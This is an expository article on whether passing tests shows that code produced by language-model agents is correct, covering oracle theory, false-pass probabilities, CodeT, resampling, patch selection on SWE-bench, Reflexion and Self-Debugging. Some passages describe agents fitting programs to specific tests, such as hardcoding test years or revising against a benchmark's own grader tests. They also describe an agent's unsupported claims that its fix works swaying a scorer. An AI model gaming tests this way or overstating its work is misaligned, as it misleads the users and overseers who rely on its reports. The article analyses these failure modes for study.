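# Test results in code agents: whether a pass certifies the delivered program

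## What a passing test shows and what certifying would take

A code agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. The model itself only produces text. It acts through the software around it, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness: tools, sandboxes, memory, and channels that return the result of each command to the model. An agent in a harness can write a function, run it, read the error message and change the function. It can also write its own tests, and the paper includes regression tests among the things that agents create and execute as they work.

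A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which defines the correct result for that input. Agents usually work with tests in a loop. The agent writes a draft, runs the tests, reads which failed and how, revises the draft and runs them again. It stops when every test passes, or when time or money runs out, and hands over its last version. The delivered artifact is the exact patch, library or program that the user receives.

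Whether the tests in this loop help the agent produce better code is a separate question from whether a pass is good evidence that the delivered program is correct. A test suite can help a great deal and still be poor evidence, as a very short function can show.

Suppose the task is to write `is_leap(year)`, which should return true for leap years in the Gregorian calendar. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. An agent writes this:

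```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The tests try a leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it gives the right answer each time. But the function is wrong for three years in every 400, including 1900 and 2100. This is a false pass, in which a wrong program passes the tests. The opposite mistake, in which the tests reject a correct program, is a false fail.

### Three uses of one result

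An agent can use a test result to revise a program. Say its first draft had been `year % 4`, without the comparison. That expression gives 0 for a leap year, and Python treats 0 as false, so all three tests fail. The agent reads the output, sees that the answers are backwards and adds `== 0`. The suite helped the agent fix this error even though it had no test for 1900.

An agent can also use test results to select among programs. If it writes ten drafts and keeps one that passes, it only needs tests that correct drafts pass more often than wrong ones. With a suite that rejects half of the wrong drafts and none of the correct ones, picking a draft that passes is more likely to yield a correct program than picking at random.

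Accepting a program requires more from the tests. Someone will rely on this one artifact for inputs that nobody tried, and the fact that it beat nine others is little assurance that it will handle them correctly. The tests therefore have to certify the program, that is, give strong evidence that it meets its specification beyond the inputs in the suite. The specification is everything the program is required to do, whether or not anyone has written it all down. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch that passes the available tests "plausible", whether or not it is correct. In practice, one run often serves all three purposes. The run that ends the revising is also the one the agent reports as its reason for being done.

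### Four conditions for a pass to certify

First, the test's expected results have to be right. Someone who misremembers the leap-year rule might write a test that requires `is_leap(1900)` to be true. A correct function then fails, and the version that only checks divisibility by four passes. An agent that revises until every test passes will remove the century rule from a draft that had it. This risk is clear when a model writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests.

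*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines when a test oracle is complete and when it is sound. Both definitions depend on the specification, which the paper treats as the ideal notion of correctness rather than any document that tries to capture it. An oracle is complete for a test if a program that behaves correctly on that test always passes, and sound if a program that passes has always behaved correctly on it. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is incomplete if 1.3334 is precise enough, because it rejects a correct result. Staats and colleagues say that sound oracles are rare in practice, since an oracle often checks only some of a program's outputs or stored state. A test that checks only that `is_leap(1900)` returns without crashing is an extreme case.

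The tests also have to cover the specification. The three years in the example cover the divide-by-four rule but only half of the century rule, because they include a century year that is a leap year (2000) but none that isn't. Code coverage is no substitute, because a rule missing from the code has no line to execute. The wrong function has a single statement, so any test executes 100% of it.

Certifying the program also requires that the agent did not fit it to the particular tests. If 1900 is added to the suite, an agent can pass by writing the century rule or by writing `if year == 1900: return False`, but the second version is still wrong for 1800 and 2100. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) imagined the programmer as an antagonist who knows the testing method, and observed that such a programmer could adjust a program to pass its tests while it remained incorrect.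 Repeated revision against a fixed list of cases can have the same effect without any bad intent. The risk is greatest with in-loop tests, which the agent can run while it works, whether or not it can read their source. Held-out tests give the agent much less to fit to, because it can neither run nor read them and they run only after it has submitted its work.

Finally, the tests have to run the code that is delivered. The agent may write a correct `is_leap` in a scratch file and test it there, but leave the application importing an older function. Or the test file may import `isleap` from Python's own `calendar` module, which is correct, and never run the new code. In both cases the tested code does pass, but the result doesn't show whether the delivered program works.

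### How much a pass is worth

The conditions are matters of degree, and a little probability shows what the degrees do. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is correct before anyone tests it. Let *s* be the share of correct programs that pass the suite, and *f* the share of wrong programs that pass it. Among all drafts, a fraction *ps* are correct and pass, while a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing draft is correct is therefore the correct passes divided by all the passes:

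P(correct | pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a test suite never rejects a correct program (*s* = 1) and passes one wrong program in five (*f* = 0.2). If half of the agent's drafts are correct, a draft that passes has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% chance of being correct. On a harder task, where only one draft in twenty is correct, 1,000 drafts would include 50 correct ones, which all pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which 190 pass. Of the 240 passing drafts, 50, or 21%, are correct.

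The test suite is the same in both cases, and 20% of wrong programs pass it in each. But the share of passing programs that are wrong is 17% in one case and 79% in the other. The phrase "the false-pass rate" is ambiguous because it could mean either quantity, and the second is the one that matters to whoever receives the program.

The table gives the chance that a passing draft is correct for a few other values, with *s* = 1 throughout.

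| Chance that a draft is correct (*p*) | 20% of wrong programs pass | 5% of wrong programs pass | 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

On the hardest tasks in the table, even if a suite rejects 99% of wrong programs, about one in six of the programs that pass is still wrong. Rejecting correct programs also makes a pass less reliable. If the original suite rejected half of the correct drafts, the share of passing programs that are correct would drop from 21% to 12%.

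An agent that keeps trying until a draft passes is more likely to end up with a passing program, but that program is no more likely to be correct than one that passed on the first try. Suppose the agent writes each draft independently and delivers the first that passes. In the harder case, each draft has a 24% chance of passing, with 5 points from correct drafts and 19 from wrong ones. The agent will need about four drafts on average, but however many it takes, the chance that the delivered draft is correct is 5/24, which is again 21%.

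The suite raises the share of delivered programs that are correct from 5% to 21%. That is a fourfold improvement from a mediocre set of tests, but about four in five delivered programs are still wrong.

When tasks vary in difficulty, redrawing can even make a pass less informative. Suppose half of the tasks are easier (*p* = 0.5) and half are harder (*p* = 0.05), with the same suite quality on both. If the agent gets one draft per task, 65% of the passing drafts are correct, because most passes come from easy tasks. If it redraws until something passes, every hard task eventually contributes a pass too, and the figure falls to 52%. The share of all tasks that end with a correct program still rises from 27.5% to 52%, so someone counting solved tasks would see a large gain even though a person who receives one passing program has less reason to trust it.

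Real revision is more complicated than redrawing because an agent that reads its failures does not produce independent drafts. A genuine repair raises *p*. Fitting to the tests raises *f*, because revision has shaped the remaining wrong programs to pass. The formula still holds for the last draft, but only with that draft's values of *p* and *f*, which are hard to know.

One established way to estimate *f* is to plant faults and count how many the tests catch. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes this as mutation adequacy, scored as the percentage of altered programs that the tests detect, excluding alterations that do not change the program's behaviour. A score of 80% corresponds to *f* = 0.2 for the planted faults, but an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

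### What the classical theory allows

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the best-known statement about the limits of testing, that it can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He presented the line, which is usually quoted alone, as the corollary of an argument about a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for.

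This argument applies only while the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, and Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to take its internal structure into account. In the leap-year function, for example, if reading the code establishes that the answer depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400, then 400 tests, one per remainder, are enough to determine whether the function is correct for every year. That result depends on the reasoning about the code as well as the tests. If someone added the line `if year == 1900`, the reasoning would fail because the answer would no longer depend on the remainder alone. A machine-checked proof goes further and covers all the inputs by argument.

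He also pointed out that if a program has many components and each must be right, the chances multiply. A hundred components that are each 99% likely to be correct make a program that is correct about 37% of the time. So *p* tends to fall as the program grows, and a given test suite certifies less about a large program than about a small one.

Five years later, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra. Tests are properly structured if they satisfy a test criterion (a rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests) that is both reliable and valid. As Zhu and colleagues restate these terms, a criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying it passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test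 set satisfying the criterion can reveal that error.

If a test criterion is both valid and reliable, one successful test set that satisfies it implies a correct program. Suppose the program passes such a set but still contains an error. Validity means that some other set satisfying the criterion makes the program fail. Reliability means that the program passes that set too. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

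The divide-by-four function shows how each property can hold without the other. The criterion "any three years" is valid, since the three could include 1900, which exposes the mistake. It is not reliable, since the function passes on other choices, such as 2023, 2024 and 2000. The criterion "any years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because the function passes every such test set, but for the same reason it is not valid. Testing one year for each remainder after division by 400 has both properties, provided that the program's result depends only on that remainder.

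That proviso is hard to meet in practice. Zhu and colleagues report that researchers soon recognised, following work by Howden in 1976, that no computable criterion meets both requirements in general. The field turned to approximations such as executing every statement or every branch, though Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that covering all statements, or even all paths, is not usually enough. After two decades of such work, Zhu and colleagues still found it unclear exactly how any particular criterion relates to the correctness of software that satisfies it. The theorem therefore leaves Dijkstra's verdict largely intact, but it identifies what a tester would have to know about the program before a pass could count as proof.

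### The statistical bound and where it lapses

Random testing supports a weaker, statistical claim and requires no knowledge of the code. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *q* of the inputs it will meet. The chance that it succeeds on all of *n* independent random inputs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*. So if *n* random trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication.

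The leap-year function is wrong for three years in 400, or 0.75% of them. If a tester draws 400 years at random, the bound is also 3/400, and the faulty function has just under a 5% chance of passing on all of them. With 100 random years, that chance is 47%. Even when the bound holds, it limits how often the program fails and does not show that the program is correct. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), Dijkstra called random sampling hopelessly inadequate, arguing that it will miss whole classes of critical cases.

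The bound also requires the test inputs to follow the distribution of real use, which Hamlet calls the operational distribution. For payroll software that only handles years from 1901 to 2099, the faulty function has a failure rate of zero. For a genealogist with records from 1900 it fails constantly, and passing any number of tests on recent years gives no evidence about those failures. Hamlet's own example is a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that nearly all uniformly random inputs lack, so random testing exercises cases that never occur. He also raised a deeper objection, that a large program may consist mostly of special cases written under different circumstances, so that correct behaviour on one doesn't predict correct behaviour on another. For such a program there may be no suitable distribution to sample from. Developers mostly choose their tests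 by hand, to probe a boundary or to record an old bug. This may be the better way to find faults, but it gives no basis for the 3/*n* calculation.

The bound does not hold if the code changed in response to the tests, because the derivation assumes the program was fixed before the inputs were drawn. An agent that sees 400 randomly chosen years with their answers could write a function that looks up those 400 and returns false for every other year. The function passes every test, so the formula gives a failure rate below 0.75%, but over any long range of years it is wrong on nearly a quarter of them. Ordinary retrying also weakens the bound, though less obviously. A program with a 0.75% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 400 random tests, but if an agent tries twenty such programs that fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

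A fresh sample, drawn after the program has stopped changing, restores the guarantee. This is close to Hamlet's idea of a release test, in which someone assesses a given program and testing then ends. If the program fails and the agent goes back to editing, the sample has been used for debugging, and the next version needs a new one.

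## CodeT: choosing among candidate programs with generated tests

A code model that gets a problem wrong on its first try will often get it right within the next hundred. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems, each with about eight tests that decide whether a program counts as correct. OpenAI's code-cushman-001, an early Codex model, solved 33.5% of these problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.4% of the problems. But the user wants a single program, so the system needs a way to pick a correct one from the hundred.

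In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap without human-written tests. Their method, CodeT, has the same model write both the programs and the tests, then looks for agreement between the two.

### From a hundred programs to one

CodeT first samples programs from the problem description, 100 per problem on HumanEval, and then prompts the model for tests. The test prompt contains the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking its correctness, and the word `assert`, which the model completes with an input and an expected output. A hundred completions gave about 400 usable tests per problem. The researchers had removed the worked examples from the descriptions so that the model could not copy correct answers from them.

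Next, CodeT runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and delivers any program from the highest-scoring group.

In the paper's small example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3, and a third program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the pair ranks higher even though the third program passes more tests. For instance, the pair could compute `n * n` and `n ** 2`, and the third program could compute `n + n`. All three return 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, so tests on those inputs can't distinguish them. Only the pair passes a test that expects 9 for 3. Tests that expect 6 for 3 and 2 for 1 are wrong, and only the incorrect program passes them.

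In their experiments, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs, because they thought that the tests should count for more. The pair above still wins, by 4.2 to 4. The square root matters more in an example they present as a success, where the task is to remove the vowels from a text. In that example, 41 programs did not handle capital letters and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct programs passed 170. Multiplying by the number of programs itself would have picked the wrong group, by 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group wins by 947 to 941.

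The strongest model in the study, code-davinci-002, gained the most on HumanEval. MBPP in the table is another set of basic Python problems, and CodeContests contains problems from programming competitions.

| Benchmark | One program | CodeT's choice | At least one sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (100 samples) | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP (100 samples) | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
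| CodeContests (1,000 samples) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

These were large gains in 2022, and the HumanEval figure was more than 20 points above the best earlier result. But they are much weaker evidence that the chosen program can be trusted, because about a third of the programs CodeT chose on HumanEval were wrong. On CodeContests, CodeT tripled the success rate, but 98% of its choices were still wrong.

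### How good the generated tests were

CodeT can't require the winning program to pass every test, because many of the generated tests are wrong. One HumanEval task gives a list of deposits and withdrawals and asks whether the balance ever falls below zero. Some programs only checked whether the list contained a withdrawal, and these passed 255 of the tests, while the correct programs passed 248. Since a correct program passes every correct test, at least seven of the tests had the wrong expected result. CodeT chose a correct program only because 79 programs were correct and six had this mistake.

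Counting passed tests while ignoring group size therefore works badly with a weak model. With code-cushman-001, this method selected a correct program for 29.9% of the problems, compared with 33.5% when the model generated one program and no selection was used. Counting only the programs in each group gave 41.2%, and using both counts gave 44.5%. The tests were better with code-davinci-002, and counting passed tests alone gave 58.4%, compared with 47.0% for one program.

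Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the tests directly by running each one on the benchmark's reference solution and counting it as correct if that solution passed. The Codex models wrote much more accurate tests than two open models, InCoder and CodeGen. They also wrote fewer "toxic" tests, meaning tests that some generated program passes but the reference solution fails. Models that wrote better tests gained more from CodeT.

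Code coverage barely reflected this difference. InCoder's tests executed 94.0% of the statements in the reference solutions, and code-davinci-002's tests executed 95.7%. But InCoder's tests more often had the wrong expected output. When the researchers used code-davinci-002's tests instead to choose among InCoder's programs, InCoder's HumanEval score rose from 20.6% to 26.8%.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, was described in the same year and relied less on generated answers. It discarded candidate programs that failed the example cases in the problem statement. It also ran candidates on generated inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. This grouping doesn't use expected results, so wrong ones can't affect it.

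Chen and colleagues rebuilt AlphaCode's clustering step, using inputs from their own tests because AlphaCode's input generator was not available. Clustering reached 55.1% on HumanEval with code-davinci-002, ten points below CodeT. One reason is that programs returning nothing, or zero, for every input agree with each other and so form a large cluster.

On hard problems, discarding every program that failed a worked example did better than CodeT. When Chen and colleagues added one such example to each CodeContests problem, the model solved 1.0% of the problems with a single program. CodeT raised this to 3.2%, and the filter raised it to 9.9%. Applying CodeT after the filter gave 9.6%. So one example with a trustworthy answer helped more than up to 250 generated tests. On the introductory problems of APPS, an easier benchmark, the filter gave 43.6%, CodeT gave 47.3%, and both together gave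 49.6%.

### When wrong programs agree

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are diverse, so two of them will rarely pass the same set of tests. Chen and colleagues took the idea from RANSAC, an algorithm that fits a model to noisy data by looking for the largest set of points that agree.

The first assumption literally holds, because each sample is a separate draw and the model sees no program when it writes a test, unlike an agent that writes its patch and its tests in one run. But separate draws from one model can still repeat the same misunderstanding, and then the second assumption fails.

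Suppose the description of the earlier leap-year function includes the century rule, but the model tends to overlook it. Of ten sampled programs, six check only whether 4 divides the year, three are correct, and one always returns false. The model also writes ten tests. Six have correct answers for 2000, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. Three wrongly expect 1800, 1900 and 2100 to be leap years, and one correctly expects that 2200 is not.

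| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 only | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Correct | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Always false | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The group of programs based on the misreading wins easily, even with the square root (7.3 × 3 = 22 against 12). More samples don't help, because a thousand programs and a thousand tests in the same proportions would give the same ratio between the scores.

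If the model had tested no century years except 2000, the first two groups would have merged, because their programs would have passed the same tests. CodeT would then pick at random from nine programs, six of them wrong. Even if all four century tests had the right answer, the programs with the misreading would still score higher under plain multiplication, by 36 to 30, although using the square root would reverse the result.

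On 53 HumanEval problems, almost a third of the benchmark, CodeT ranked a group of incorrect programs first even though code-cushman-001 had also written a correct one. Chen and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. In one case, the task is to find the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen programs reset their running total whenever it drops below zero, which is the method for finding the largest sum. They passed 102 generated tests, and CodeT ranked them above seven correct programs that passed 96.

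Using a different model to write the tests might help, but the errors of different models are correlated too. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) estimated correlations between 0.67 and 0.96 for pairs of models' success on the same problems in CodeContests and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Two models can fail on the same problem by making different mistakes, but some more direct evidence of shared mistakes comes from mathematics. On another set of problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

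### Trying again until something passes

A simpler selection method is to sample programs until one passes the tests, then deliver that one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, evaluated this method using human-written tests. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then used the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to check which of those were correct.

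Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Resampling cannot bring a weak model up to a strong model's first-try accuracy if the weak model's passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. For this reason, several of the tested models could not reach GPT-4o's single-try accuracy. The typical false passes were small oversights. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

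They then scored each result, giving 1 point for a correct program, subtracting a fixed penalty for a wrong one that passed, and giving 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on the number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even though the tries themselves carried no penalty. A passing program is worth delivering only if its chance of being correct exceeds 4/5, because below that the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. Later passes come mostly from the harder problems, where they are less reliable. The best number of tries was zero for a model whose passes were unreliable enough.

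The size of the effect varied by model. False passes rose steeply with more tries for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The researchers left generated tests for later work, but expected them to add false fails and perhaps widen the gap between weak and strong models.

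Iyengar found that an average of 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two rates have different denominators. Iyengar's is the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with the strength of the model. The ceiling in the earlier paper depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger.

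The strong model's passing programs can be wrong less often even though the tests miss a far larger share of its wrong programs, because it writes fewer wrong programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model's programs are correct 10% of the time and the strong model's 90%. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Since the share of wrong programs that the tests miss depends on the model, a team that measured it on last year's model would need to measure it again for a new one.

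### Choosing among patches in whole repositories

Work on selection has since moved from short functions to repositories with thousands of files. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The agent submits a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes held-out tests. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that resolved 34.4% of these issues in one run. When the agent ran 26 times on each issue, at least one run succeeded for 64.4% of the issues. They compared two ways of choosing among the 26 patches.

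One scorer used tests that a second agent wrote for the issue after exploring the repository. It discarded patches that did worse than the others on the repository's existing tests, then counted how many of the new tests each remaining patch passed. This reached 43.7%. The other was an execution-free scorer, a language model that reads the task, the agent's whole transcript and the patch, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. It reached 42.8%.

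The two scorers had different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct patch because the tests themselves had bugs. The execution-free scorer could break ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's description of its work. When Jain and colleagues showed it only the final patch, its result fell to 37.6%. In one transcript that it wrongly accepted, the passages with the most weight were the agent's statements that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked.

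Combining the scorers gave 51.0%. The combination keeps only the patches the execution-free scorer ranks highest, counts the tests each one passes, and breaks ties by execution-free score. It closed a little over half of the 30-point gap between a single run and always choosing the best patch. Existing tests accounted for part of this gain, since the combination reached 47.4% without any generated tests.

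A scorer that is good at choosing among patches can do harm when it is given only one. Iyengar took runs from the same project and gave the execution-free scorer one patch per issue, accepting the patch only if it scored above 0.5. The share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the scorer rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches.

Stronger agents also need better scorers. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested four earlier scorers on 32 runs of Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolved 67.0% of the issues in a single run. Selecting runs with three of the scorers lowered the result to between 65.0% and 66.2%, while the fourth, which ran tests, raised it to 67.6%. The paper's own execution-free scorer, also called SWE-RM, reached 74.6%. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, it raised the result from 51.6% to 62.0%. Part of the improvement came from reading longer transcripts,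 since a version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the runs.

Shum and colleagues also checked whether SWE-RM's scores matched the actual rate of correct patches, so that patches scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the average gap between the two was about 5 percentage points. Such a score is more useful than a count of passed tests to someone deciding whether to accept a patch. But SWE-RM learned from transcripts that its developers had labelled by running tests, so its score estimates the chance that a patch would pass tests of that kind. Although it runs no tests when it scores a patch, it can still overlook errors that those tests missed.

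Results from October 2026 are much higher, mainly because the agents are better. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chose among patches from four agents and reached 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.2% for a single agent and 80.6% for the next-best selection method. The system keeps rewriting the repository's tests until at least one test passes on some of the patches and fails on others. A separate agent then looks at the difference and decides which patch is right. Removing the repeated attempts lowered the score by 9.2 points, more than the 5-point gain over a single agent. *TEX* (2026) instead uses a majority vote over test runs. It reports 86.4% on tasks from the same benchmark family, where a perfect choice among four candidates would give 88.7%.

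TestGRAD's stopping rule makes sense for choosing among patches but would be odd for deciding whether to accept one. A demanding test that all four patches pass doesn't help choose among them, though it would be some reason to trust whichever one is delivered. If all four share a mistake, a test that exposes it fails on every patch, so the system can't use it to choose and keeps looking for a test that separates them.

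*SWEPatchTest* (2026) trained a fairly small open model to write tests for repository issues. After training, the model's tests rejected wrong patches at a rate of 64% and accepted correct ones at a rate of 50%. If these rates are simple shares of patches, a patch with a 50% chance of being correct before testing would have about a 59% chance after passing.

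## Reflexion and Self-Debugging: revising code until the tests pass

CodeT can only choose among programs that have already been generated, so it may discard a draft that needs just one more comparison to be correct. Reflexion and Self-Debugging try to repair such drafts. Both run the program, return the result to the model and ask for a new version, repeating this up to a fixed number of rounds.

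*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano et al., 2023) divides the work among three components. An actor, which is a language model, writes the program, and an evaluator scores it. If the program fails, a self-reflection model reads the attempt and its result and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to change. The actor reads this note before trying again. The model's weights don't change, so lessons from a failed attempt carry over only through these notes. The memory usually holds one to three notes, but only one for programming. The loop stops when the evaluator passes the program or the attempts run out.

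For programming tasks, the evaluator is a set of tests that the model writes from the problem description. The system drops any test that isn't valid code and keeps at most six of the rest, but it has no independent way to check their expected results.

### One task in two rounds

In HumanEval's `match_parens` task, a program must determine whether two strings of parentheses can be joined, in either order, to form a balanced string. In the Reflexion paper's example, the first draft only checks whether the two strings together contain as many opening parentheses as closing ones. It therefore wrongly accepts `)(` and `()`, which can only be joined as `)(()` or `())(`, neither of which is balanced.

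This draft fails one of the model's own tests. In its reflection, the model traces the failure to the program checking only whether the counts are equal and ignoring the order of the parentheses. In the second round, the actor writes a program that builds both joined strings, runs a `check` function on each and returns "Yes" if either is balanced.

Reflexion repaired the program only because the first draft failed a test. If the model had written six tests without a pair like the one above, the counting version would have passed in round one and Reflexion would have delivered it.

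### A pass on HumanEval and a pass on MBPP

The usual score for such systems is pass@1, the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes the benchmark's own tests. On HumanEval's Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On 40 hard LeetCode problems, it solved six, compared with three for GPT-4 alone. But on MBPP it scored 77.1%, three points below GPT-4 alone.

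Shinn and colleagues traced this difference to the generated tests. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. On HumanEval, then, passing a few unchecked tests written by the model was fairly good grounds for accepting a program. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because programs were counted as wrong only if they failed HumanEval's own tests, which miss some errors.

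GPT-4's first drafts were correct about 80% of the time on both benchmarks. Programs that passed were correct almost 99% of the time on HumanEval but only 84% on MBPP, so a passing program on MBPP was only slightly more likely to be correct than a first draft.

Reflexion also reports that 40% of the programs that failed the generated tests on HumanEval were correct, as were 59% on MBPP. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that about 5% of wrong programs passed on HumanEval and about 70% on MBPP if the figures describe first drafts, or about 14% and 52% if they describe final programs. Either way, the same model using the same method wrote far weaker tests for MBPP than for HumanEval, although both are sets of short Python problems, and a user who saw only the pass would not have known.

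False passes can explain why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but they can't by themselves explain why it scored below the baseline. If a wrong first draft passes, the loop delivers it unchanged, so the score stays the same. The loop must therefore have broken some correct drafts, unless its first drafts happened to be worse than the baseline's. It only revises drafts that fail, so the damage would have started with false fails. Shinn and colleagues considered false fails the lesser problem, because the model may identify a bad test and leave its program unchanged. On MBPP, it would have needed to do this for most of the programs that failed.

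Reflexion also reports what happened when parts of the system were removed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%, a difference of four problems. Without generated tests, the system had no check for when a program was finished, and the model kept making harmful edits and solved 52%. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as the baseline. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's fixes did not address them. The loop also did not help starchat-beta, a much weaker model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it.

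Shinn and colleagues list the lack of "a formal guarantee for success" among Reflexion's disadvantages. They also name several kinds of function whose expected results are hard to specify, including those that behave randomly, call outside services, depend on the hardware or run in parallel.

### Self-Debugging and the benchmark's own tests

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of feedback. The simplest is a sentence telling the model that its program is wrong. Unit-test feedback adds the failed test and the program's actual output. The model can also explain its code line by line, as in rubber duck debugging, or write a trace of the program's execution on a sample input. This trace is the model's own account, since the method doesn't record the variables' real values. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful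 repairs took no more than three.

In one Self-Debugging example, the model translates a C++ function that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial into Python. Dividing two integers in C++ drops the remainder, but Python's `/` keeps the fraction. For an input of 9, the correct result in the test is 1, but the Python version returns 1.8. After seeing this failure, the model replaces `/` with `//`, which rounds down, and the translation works.

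The researchers used three benchmarks. In Spider, the model writes database queries that answer English questions, and it gets no tests. In TransCoder, it translates 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests for each. MBPP has three tests per problem. The table shows the scores before and after debugging when the model explained its code and received any available test results.

| Benchmark | Benchmark tests the model could see | Codex (code-davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
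|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | none | 77.5% → 80.8% | 73.2% → 73.6% |
| TransCoder | all 10 | 80.4% → 92.5% | 77.3% → 90.4% |
| MBPP | 1 of 3 | 61.4% → 69.8% | 72.8% → 80.4% |

Much of the improvement came from running the tests. When GPT-4 had to judge its programs without running them, its best gain shrank from 13 points to about one on TransCoder and from about eight points to 3.6 on MBPP. Codex's MBPP score fell to 57.6% when it had neither test results nor an explanation. Explanation alone was more useful on Spider's hardest queries, where it raised Codex's accuracy by nine points. Typical mistakes there were small omissions, such as a missing condition, that the model could find by comparing its explanation with the question.

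On TransCoder, the model revises its translations against the same ten tests that determine its score. The 90.4% therefore measures how often GPT-4 passed those tests within the allowed rounds. The experiment has no other tests that could reveal how many of the passing translations were wrong.

Shinn and colleagues argued that systems that revise code using a benchmark's own tests, such as Self-Debugging, are ineligible for a pass@1 score. Pass@1 is meant to measure a single submission, and running the grader's tests between drafts amounts to submitting each draft and reporting the best outcome. In their view, Reflexion qualifies because it revises against tests that the model wrote itself.

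This objection applies fully to TransCoder but not to Spider. MBPP falls in between, because the model sees only one of the three tests. If it had merely fitted its program to that test, the program would probably have failed the other two. GPT-4's eight-point gain on MBPP is therefore better evidence of improved programs than its larger gain on TransCoder, although two held-out tests are still very few. Some later work also withholds some tests during repair. When a benchmark has public and private tests, *InspectCoder* (2025) uses only the public ones during repair and the full set for the final score.

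Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to Reflexion in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, writing that it evaluates programs with hidden benchmark tests before repairing them. If so, Reflexion's 91% score would have the same flaw as the scores its authors criticised. But the procedure in the Reflexion paper has no such step, and the 2025 paper makes the claim only in passing.

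### Repair compared with fresh drafts

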